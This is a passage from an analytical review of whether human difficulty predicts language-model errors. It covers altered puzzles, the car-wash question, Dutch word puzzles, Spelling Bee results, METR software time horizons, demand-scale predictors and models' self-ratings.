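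### Whether models recalled the original solution

Malek and colleagues used two methods to find out whether the models were reproducing solutions to the original puzzles. They first had people read the full solutions of eight models and mark any reasoning or assumptions wrongly carried over from the originals. Of o1's 97 solutions, 38 contained such material, and 32 of those reached a wrong answer. Since o1 got 39 simplified puzzles wrong, about four in five of its errors involved recall. The share was between 73% and 91% for the other seven models. In the most extreme cases, which they call delirium, the model gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle. o1 did this 22 times and Gemini 1.5 Pro did it 40 times.

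Recall did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the simplified chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out a single colour, and answered yes on that basis. Its reasoning left out the direct solution, in which the purple and yellow chameleons pair off. The answer was correct, but the reasoning was invalid because the absence of one obstacle does not prove that something is possible.

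For the second method, the researchers changed the setting of 64 of the simplified puzzles but kept the logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, they switch to the third team. If a model fails on the chameleons but succeeds on the football fans, it can evidently solve the problem, so the familiar wording must have caused the failure.

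| Model | Original | Simplified | Simplified, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this test, including the four not shown here, did better with the new setting. However, the way the researchers chose the puzzles exaggerates the improvement. When they wrote the simplified versions, they revised any puzzle for which large models did not still give the old solution. When they produced the new settings, they had a model rewrite the puzzle and started again if that model could not solve the result. They were therefore comparing puzzles that models tended to fail with puzzles that at least one model could solve, so some improvement would be likely even if recall played no part. For o3, the gain of five points amounts to only about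 three puzzles.

The annotated solutions are stronger evidence, because the models' own output contains the old reasoning. But recall probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even with the new setting, o1 scored 18 points lower on the simplified puzzles than on the originals, although the simplified ones were supposed to be obvious.

### The car-wash question

The car-wash question resembles a common type of question rather than one famous puzzle. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon asked ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity this question, and all four said to walk.

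Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, then ran a larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose to walk. Opper then asked every model the question ten more times.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
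|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

The overall success rate hardly changed with repetition, going from 11 out of 53 (21%) on the single run to 106 out of 530 (20%) on the repeated runs, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. Repeating the test helped distinguish consistent models from lucky ones. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, was right on the single run and wrong on all ten repeats. Its correct answer relied on the claim that walking pollutes more than driving, because the walker burns calories and producing food takes energy.

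Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose walking.

### How strongly distance outweighed the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much each part of the question influenced the answer. They used six open models, whose probabilities for each possible answer they could read directly, and set the distance at 100 metres. For each version of the question, they calculated a score:

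s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. The six models' average scores ranged from 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for walking, to 13.8, which corresponds to odds of roughly a million to one. All six models favoured walking in all six wordings tested.

Next, they replaced one part of the question at a time and recorded how far the score moved. Their published ratio is the size of the shift from changing the distance divided by the size of the shift from changing the goal of getting the car washed. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, replacing the distance with a contradictory one moved the score by −30.3, strongly towards driving. Replacing the goal with a contradictory one moved it by +3.5. The ratio is 30.3 / 3.5, or about 8.7.

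| Model | Shift from contradicting the distance | Shift from contradicting the goal | Ratio | Ratio with neutral replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −30.3 | +3.5 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −30.3 | +0.8 | 38.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −23.8 | +0.7 | 32.6 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.8 | −0.4 | 29.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −7.7 | +0.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −3.0 | −0.2 | 14.4 | 2.2 |

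The range of 8.7 to 38 depends heavily on the choice of replacement. The last column uses the researchers' figures for neutral wording, which neither supports nor contradicts the original, and gives a range of only 1.2 to 19. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the goal's effect, is often close to zero. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio as qualitative evidence only.

The ratio also ignores the direction of each shift. If nobody needs to wash a car, walking becomes the better choice, so changing the goal should raise the score. With neutral wording, it raised Qwen3-4B's score by 7.5. The car-wash goal therefore shifted that model towards driving, but by far too little.

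In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared trips to a car wash and a coffee shop at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that understood the problem would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, all six models recommended walking when the car wash was close and driving when it was far away, much as they did for the coffee shop. They switched from walking to driving between about 800 metres and 3 kilometres. The car-wash goal made them more likely to recommend driving, but distance still affected every model's recommendation.

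### Familiar wording and familiar answers

The simplified puzzles and the car-wash question both suggest that a model learns which answers usually follow which kinds of wording. For a short trip, the usual advice is to walk. Making the errand a car wash changes the right answer but very little of the text. Likewise, changing 13 chameleons to 15 makes the puzzle easy for a person, who can now pair off two equal groups. But the text is still almost identical to that of a well-known puzzle whose solution depends on remainders, so the change can mislead the model.

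*BrainBench* (2026) offers a similar explanation for brainteasers in which an object has to travel with its owner. Models averaged 40% on its questions with unstated physical constraints, and the paper argues that the most obvious answer to each would be right in most similar-sounding situations.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, because a model that lacked the knowledge could not improve as much as these models did when only the prompt changed. Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 500 questions with unstated requirements, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right ten times out of ten. A small hint, such as emphasising the words "my car", raised the average score of 14 models from 59% to 75%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when its instructions contained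 only a method for reasoning through a problem in stages. When the same method was part of a longer prompt from a real product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts.

Some results fit the explanation less well. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, models scored 63% with strong cues, 56% with medium ones and 60% with weak ones, whereas stronger cues should cause more errors if the familiar cue simply overpowered everything else. Li and colleagues conclude that models mainly fail to work out the unstated requirement at all, rather than working it out and giving it too little weight. None of these experiments examined training data or the models' internal workings, so their only evidence for the mechanism is the pattern of answers.

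### Whether the question is ambiguous

One could defend "walk" by arguing that the question doesn't specify where the car is. It may already be at the car wash, or the person may only want to see whether there is a queue. In the Opper test, the models had to choose one of two options and could not ask for clarification.

The distance experiment counts against the idea that models assumed the car was already at the car wash. If it were, nobody could drive it there from any distance, but the models recommended driving for longer trips. An errand that did not require the car would fit the pattern better, since the best choice would then depend on distance. However, the wording in that experiment was about getting the car washed, so this reading is unnatural. The reasons that models gave in the Opper test do not support it either. They included fuel and convenience, but no stated assumption that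 the car could stay at home.

### How people answer

For Opper's human baseline, Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgements from large numbers of people, put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. The question's human difficulty is therefore 28.5%, which is far from Wunderlich's description of it as something "any human instinctively knows". That would put it close to the anagram "myyum" on Zhou and colleagues' scale of perceived difficulty.

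Some of the wrong answers must have come from people who were not paying attention. But for inattention to explain all of them, 57% of the participants would have had to pick at random. It seems more likely that many participants made the same mistake as the models. This also makes the models' errors harder to detect, because people who would choose to walk are unlikely to object when a model tells them to.

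Wunderlich compares the result with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. The percentages are similar, but the human figure is the share of people who got the question right once, and it does not measure whether each person would give the same answer again. GPT-5 gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so a user who had seen it succeed could not count on it succeeding the next time.

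There is no comparable figure for Unpuzzles. Malek and colleagues intended the answers to be immediately obvious, but they did not test this on people. Readers who know the original puzzles might well skim the simplified versions and give the old answer too.

### Paired questions in July 2026

Li and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in July 2026, with ten models and 100 everyday scenarios. Each scenario has one version with an unstated requirement and one without it. In a pair from their earlier benchmark, for example, someone wants either to get a car washed or just to pick up a gift card from the car wash. A model that has only learned to output "drive" will get the first right and may get the second wrong. Twenty-two trained raters also chose between the options.

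| | Car-wash type (16 scenarios) | All 100 scenarios | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96% | 99% | 81% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 96% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 94% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 92% | 69% |
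| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 80% | 61% |
| Trained raters | – | 97% | 90% |

The best models matched or beat the raters when the requirement was present, and four of them made almost no errors on scenarios where an object has to be in a particular place, as at the car wash. GPT-5.4 and several others still failed on about half or more of these scenarios, although most of them did well on other kinds of requirement.

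Every model did worse without the requirement. In 29 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 usually chose the more cautious option in both versions, even though it was correct in only one. Some of the correct answers in the middle column may therefore come from a general preference for that option. The human figures are high, and somewhat too favourable, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

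Simple instructions did not reliably fix the problem. In the earlier benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout gained six to nine points when told to list the necessary conditions before answering. In July, Li and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically significant improvement in telling the two versions apart.

The original car-wash question has become less useful as a test because so much has been written about it. In one later run on Opper's website, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving and mentioned the "AI car wash test" in its explanation. But many models still got the question wrong in the spring. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, had 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving. Another poll, *I want to wash my car*, had 28 of 44 votes for walking. The polls included different models from the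 original test, so they do not show a trend.

### Trick questions and the choice of items

A more serious objection is that researchers look for questions that models get wrong. This is clearly true of Unpuzzles, and even more so of the benchmark in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 1,145 requests with an impossible premise. For example, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, or refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and the request includes figures that make it look like a calculation problem. The researchers tried each candidate request on a strong model. If the model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better.

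Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 55% of these requests and GPT-5.5 in 46%, the best results among 12 models. Models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues also examined cases in which a model had recognised the problem but carried out the task anyway. The models could often state the relevant common sense when the researchers removed the original task. But the researchers say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

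The choice of items matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on Li and colleagues' scenarios with an unstated requirement, but only 45% on Wu and colleagues' requests. Li and colleagues kept scenarios on which human raters agreed, while Wu and colleagues kept requests on which a model failed. The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues offered two options, but Wu and colleagues required the model to point out, unprompted, that the request was impossible.

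Error rates from deliberately chosen failures therefore don't measure how often a model will fail on ordinary easy questions. They do show that a model can repeatedly make the same error on a question that people find easy, which a low average error rate would hide. The car-wash question did not come from a search by researchers, and people do make requests with unstated requirements. For their earlier benchmark, Li and colleagues had five graduate students rate how natural it would be for someone to ask each question, and revised or dropped those that scored below 3.5 out of 5.

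## Word puzzles and software tasks where human difficulty is informative

Three studies that did not use models' failures to select tasks found a clearer link between human difficulty and model accuracy. Two used word puzzles, and the third used software tasks and found by far the strongest link.

### Dutch puzzles with three clues

Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested language models on 200 puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession give "advocaat", which is a surname, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for lawyer. The puzzles are not multiple choice, and each model attempted every puzzle six times, once for each order of the clues.

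Three native speakers also attempted each puzzle, with no time limit and no reference works. They answered 54% correctly. Van Noord and Voors grouped the puzzles by how many of the three speakers solved them.

| Model | Solved by nobody (43 puzzles) | By one person (47) | By two (53) | By all three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
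| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of people who solved a puzzle. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol made about half of its errors on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, which are a fifth of the test. But it solved 72.5% of those puzzles, so a user who ignored its answers to them would discard about 31 right answers to avoid about 12 wrong ones. It also failed on nearly 5% of the puzzles that all three people solved.

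Human difficulty matters about as much for GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning as for GPT-4o. For both models, the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) are between 7.6 and 7.7 times as high in the easiest group as in the hardest. The accuracy gap between those groups is 46 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol because the newer model's accuracy cannot rise much above 95%. Mistral 7B solves too few puzzles in any group to show much of a trend.

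Three people are also too few to measure an item's difficulty precisely. If half of all Dutch speakers would solve a puzzle, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three participants miss it and the same chance that all three solve it. Some puzzles are therefore in the wrong group, which probably makes the trend look weaker than it is.

Part of the agreement seems to come from how familiar the answer is. Both models and people were more likely to find words that appear more often in Dutch newspapers, with correlations of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Clue length made little difference to either.

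Van Noord and Voors found no single explanation for why GPT-5.6 Sol solved so many puzzles that people missed. The clues come from Dutch Wikipedia, which the models may have seen in training, and this may have helped. A keyword search of the original Wikipedia descriptions picked the right answer from 2,087 candidates 69% of the time. But exposure to Wikipedia is not enough on its own, because no open-weight model scored above 40%.

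### Common words that models leave out

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) measures human difficulty much more precisely, using data on how many of 10,000 solvers found each word in 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. Players get seven letters and list as many words of at least four letters as they can, all of which must include one particular letter. With the letters A, G, I, L, N, O and W, where W is required, "wagon" counts but "along" does not.

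The researchers ran five Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations, which differed in reasoning mode and in how much text the model could produce. The rank correlation between human difficulty and a model's misses ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. Words that people found harder were therefore somewhat harder for every model. However, squaring these correlations shows that human difficulty accounts for only 8% to 18% of the variation in the models' rankings. (The paper puts the unexplained part at 60% to 80%, but its correlations imply 82% to 92%.)

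The models' scores also correlated with one another, at 0.457 on average. This is higher than the correlation in the human comparison, but the human comparison is about single words, while the comparison between models uses one score per puzzle. A puzzle has about 47 words, and averaging over them removes much of the chance variation, which tends to raise correlations. Also, 10 of the 21 pairs of models consist of two Qwen3 models. Tuck and Verma warn against reading too much into the difference. A fair test of whether models resemble each other more than they resemble people would use the same unit, either words or puzzles, for both comparisons.

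The paper's clearest evidence of disagreement between people and models is a list of ten words that over 80% of people found but models missed more than 92% of the time.

| Word | People who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |

Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour typical letter sequences and therefore miss words with doubled or repeated letters. But 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, which found few words of any kind. Across all configurations, the average four-letter word was missing from about 72% of the lists that should have included it. The average word of ten letters or more was missing from 97%, so "annotation" was no harder than other words of its length.

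The pooled figures also hide differences between models. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, and about 12 of the 195 attempts at those puzzles found it. GPT-5-mini made 15 of those attempts, so it may have found the word most of the time. There is clearer evidence that GPT-5-mini struggled with "loll". Only two of 117 attempts found that word, so GPT-5-mini must have missed it in at least seven of its nine attempts.

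The human figures may be slightly too high because the puzzle's website offers hints. A missing word is also less harmful than a wrong answer.

### Software tasks and the time experts need

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as a proxy for its difficulty. The researchers are mostly at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Their 170 tasks range from choosing the right file, which takes seconds, to programming projects that take many hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average completed most of the tasks. The researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful times.

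The average success rate across models fell steadily as the logarithm of the time humans took rose. The fit has an R² of 0.83 in the paper's plot and about 0.80 in its text, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.9. This is a much stronger relationship than the Spelling Bee study found for any model.

The figure averages over models from GPT-2 to o3, which removes many of their individual quirks, so it doesn't measure how well time predicts one model's result on one task. The kind of task also changes with length. The shortest tasks are single steps, many of them multiple-choice, while the longer ones require a series of actions on a computer. GPT-4o succeeded on 98% of the single steps, 30% of the main set of longer tasks, and none of the eight-hour research tasks. So some of the fit probably comes from the difference between these collections rather than from time alone.

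For an individual model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which one can write as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls as t grows. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For o3, h was about 110 minutes. The researchers found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is typically four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with o3's horizon would have these chances of success:

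| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 11 minutes | 88% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 18 hours | 12% |

The time a task takes humans is very informative over this whole range, but there is no sharp boundary between tasks the model can and can't do. Tasks of the same length also vary widely in how hard they are for models. Part of the reason is what Kwa and colleagues call messiness, which they scored by counting features such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Each additional feature lowered success by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

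### Whose time counts

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues also tested a few real jobs from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 93, and three models from 2024 never completed it in about 30 attempts. Their failure is surprising only if one goes by the maintainer's time. Across these jobs, contractors' times predicted the models' results better than maintainers' times did, probably because the models, like the contractors, lacked the maintainers' knowledge of the project.

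Experts' estimates can also differ greatly from measured times. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. They knew the code less well than the imagined engineer, which explains some of the difference.

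A layperson's sense of how easy a task is matches expert time even less closely. In one of the shortest tasks, the solver must identify which of four files is a shell script, a small program of typed commands. A programmer picks "run.sh" in three seconds, but someone who has never programmed may have to guess. The software results therefore support asking how long a competent person would take, which a user without the relevant skills may not know.

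### What the software tasks cannot measure

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The best models have since come close to the set's upper limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by The Decoder, says only five tasks take people 16 hours or more. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

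The human times are imprecise too. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that the time taken by an individual attempt is within a factor of about three of the task's true length 80% of the time. For tasks whose length the researchers only estimated, the factor is four.

Errors on easy tasks also distort the estimated horizons. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. To measure the effect, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improved the results, it made the best-fitting curve steeper, which lowered the estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

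The set is also too small to establish an error-free region. METR (2026) says in a separate post on limitations that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range. Even if a model succeeded on all 300, that would give only 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about 1%.

A horizon for software also does not apply to other work. According to METR, horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Even within software, OpenAI found that the price of a freelance job did not correlate with a model's success, although price should be a reasonable stand-in for working time. The post's author does not know why.

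### Whether reasoning models write more where people take longer

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda and colleagues concluded that problems that take people more thought also tend to take models more reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives figures for what is evidently the same study. On seven kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and abstract patterns, the length of models' reasoning correlated with people's average response times at between 0.34 and 0.89.

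A correlation of this kind could arise because long questions take people longer to read and give a model more to work through. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with questions that ask for the best explanation of something. Question length alone had a correlation of 0.669 with response time. After adjustment for question length, the link between reasoning length and response time was still highly statistically significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

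The pattern does not hold for every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared human response times with the length of models' reasoning on 50 items containing made-up words. o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer, but the study found no general match across reasoning models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models and found no change in how well their effort matched human effort.

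These results are about effort, and a model that writes more may avoid an error it would otherwise have made. Maximum reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 26 percentage points on the Dutch puzzles that none of the three people had solved, compared with 8 points on those that all three had solved. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* points out that similar effort does not mean people and models reason in the same way.

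### Why the correlations differ

The studies measure human difficulty in different ways and compare it with different results:

| Study | Measure of human difficulty | Model results | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux (ChatGPT 3.5) | Share of about 41 adults who failed | One answer per problem | Almost none |
| Tuck and Verma | Share of 10,000 solvers who missed the word | Words each model missed | 0.28 to 0.42 |
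| Van Noord and Voors (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Answers from three people | Average of six attempts | Accuracy from 72.5% to 95.3% |
| Kwa and colleagues | Experts' working time | Average over all models | About −0.9 |

Averaging and the range of difficulty can greatly change a correlation even when the model stays the same. For the hypothetical model whose accuracy falls steadily from 60% to 31% over 30 bins, the correlation between difficulty and average accuracy in each bin is a perfect −1. For single answers, which are either right or wrong, it is only about −0.17. If a study includes only the five easiest bins, where accuracy falls from 60% to 56%, the single-answer correlation shrinks to about −0.03, and the study would need nearly 5,000 answers to distinguish it from zero.

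A study with a narrow range can also miss a sharp drop. The other hypothetical model fails everything after the fifteenth bin, so a study of only the first fifteen would find no errors and no trend. METR's tasks have an advantage here because their lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000.

Scores near 100% weaken the trend in percentage points, as they do for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the underlying relationship may be unchanged. METR found something similar in its software data, where a single value of β for all models predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than a separate value for each model did. This suggests that the odds of success fall with human time at about the same rate for weak and strong models.

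Neither explanation applies to ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, because the problems covered a wide range of human difficulty and the model made enough errors to show a trend. Bard's accuracy did fall as human difficulty rose on the same problems, so the result depends partly on the model.

How well human difficulty predicts model failure probably also depends on the kind of task. In the Dutch puzzles, rare words are harder for both people and models. In school mathematics, adults may fail because they have forgotten a rule that appears many times in a model's training data, though Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this. Long software projects give both people and models more chances to make a mistake.

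Finally, the result can depend on whether researchers measure difficulty or ask people to judge it. Judgements can work well, as the strong correlations in Zhou and colleagues' study show, but people can also misjudge how hard an item is. The car-wash question sounds trivial, yet 28.5% of people got it wrong. Researchers using ratings would probably count a model's failure on it as an error on a very easy item, while researchers using people's answers would place the question well above the easiest level.

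## Demand profiles and models' own ratings as predictors of failure

A single scale of human difficulty ranks tasks in the same order for every model, even though models have different strengths. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 18 scales, one for each kind of demand that a task can make. Several of the same researchers also worked on the 2024 study of 32 models. The preprint covers 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. *Nature* published a version of it in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

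### Rating what a task demands

Eleven of the scales cover skills such as logical reasoning, understanding text and picking out relevant information. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A separate number gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

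For each scale, a written rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three sample items per level. The researchers wanted level 3 on one scale to be comparable with level 3 on another, so they tied the levels to how rare it is for a person to solve such an item. An item's level is the lowest number l for which a random group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who solves it. (The preprint has "highest", but then an easy item would have no upper limit.) If p is the share of people who can solve the item, the condition is:

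1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

At least 95% of people can solve an item at level 0, about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. The method therefore still relies on human difficulty, but its levels are very coarse over the range that most of the earlier experiments covered. The car-wash question, which 71.5% of people got right, would be at level 1, as would a question that only 30% could answer.

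The ratings come from GPT-4o, which applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, rather than from tests on groups of these sizes. To check its ratings, five of the authors rated a sample by hand and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers used only benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%, so the collection is not well suited to studying errors on very easy tasks.

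### One item from rating to prediction

One of the published examples is a question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for natural sciences. It rated the question 3 each for understanding text, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 2 or less on the other 13 scales.

To find a model's ability on a scale, the researchers plot its accuracy at each level, using only items on which no other demand is higher. This question therefore counts only towards the applied sciences curve, at level 5. They then fit a falling logistic curve, adding a point of zero accuracy at an imaginary level 20. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

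Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. The question's demand on that scale is 4, which alone would give the model a slightly better than even chance. It got fewer than 40% of the level-5 items in natural sciences right. If its curve for applied sciences is similar, it will probably fail the question, most likely because it lacks the medical knowledge rather than because it misreads the text.

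Looking at one scale at a time ignores how demands combine. To make predictions, the researchers therefore train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, for each model. Each tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand for applied sciences is above 4. If the model solved 35% of the earlier items in the same group as a new item, the tree predicts a 35% chance of success on the new one. The forest averages the trees' predictions, without the model having to attempt the new item.

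### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared this predictor with two others that use only the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained to predict success.

The first number in each cell below is the ranking score, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (guessing scores 0.5). The second is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

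| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The trained Llama model does as well as the demand levels on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, and the embeddings are no better than guessing on new benchmarks. The bottom row best matches the situation of someone with a new kind of work, and there even the demand levels rank a failure above a success about one time in four. Reasoning models were harder to predict there, with o1 scoring 0.710 and GPT-4o 0.826. The researchers think one reason is that the collection has too few items hard enough to challenge the best models.

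The comparison does not show how much better 18 scales predict success than a single difficulty score, because neither of the other predictors is such a score. A few scales may be enough, since the researchers found that six predicted success about as well as all 18.

The ability profiles are better evidence for using more than one scale. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters got 71% and 70% of the items right. But knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning mainly improved skills such as logic and mathematics. The DeepSeek model, which is smaller, is therefore likely to fail on more questions that need specialist knowledge, and GPT-4o on more that need long deductions, even when people find both kinds of question equally hard.

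Demand levels would probably not predict errors like the one on the car-wash question. That question demands little on any scale, so the predictor would forecast success. A high atypicality rating might warn of failure on the altered logic puzzles, but only if the model doing the rating detected the alteration.

### Effort, ability and confidence

A much simpler method is to ask a model how it did. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals. The researchers treat the ratings only as signals and take no position on whether they reflect real self-monitoring.

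The table gives the ranking scores for some kinds of task, counting high effort as a sign of failure. The last row averages all 17 of the researchers' categories, which overlap.

| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.642 | 0.698 | 0.698 (effort) |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
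| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | 0.624 (effort) |
| All categories | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

Models' ratings of effort predict failure better on tasks that require reasoning, while their ratings of ability and confidence predict it better on tasks that require recalling facts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that whether a model recalls a fact correctly has little to do with effort.

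They report that the best rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points on average. Some of this gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Effort, chosen in advance, is only about 2 points better than confidence in the last row.

Models gave their confidence the maximum rating of 10 in 37% of cases, and a user cannot rank answers with the same rating. Only 6% of effort ratings were at the favourable end of the scale.

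### Self-ratings and another model's view of difficulty

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, to rate how hard each question was for a typical language model and for a typical college graduate. They used these ratings as controls to measure how much a model's own rating adds when the question's difficulty is already known.

Their measure is a pseudo-R², which is 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average success rate and 1 for perfect predictions. The table shows how much each self-rating adds to this value on the easier of their two sets of tasks.

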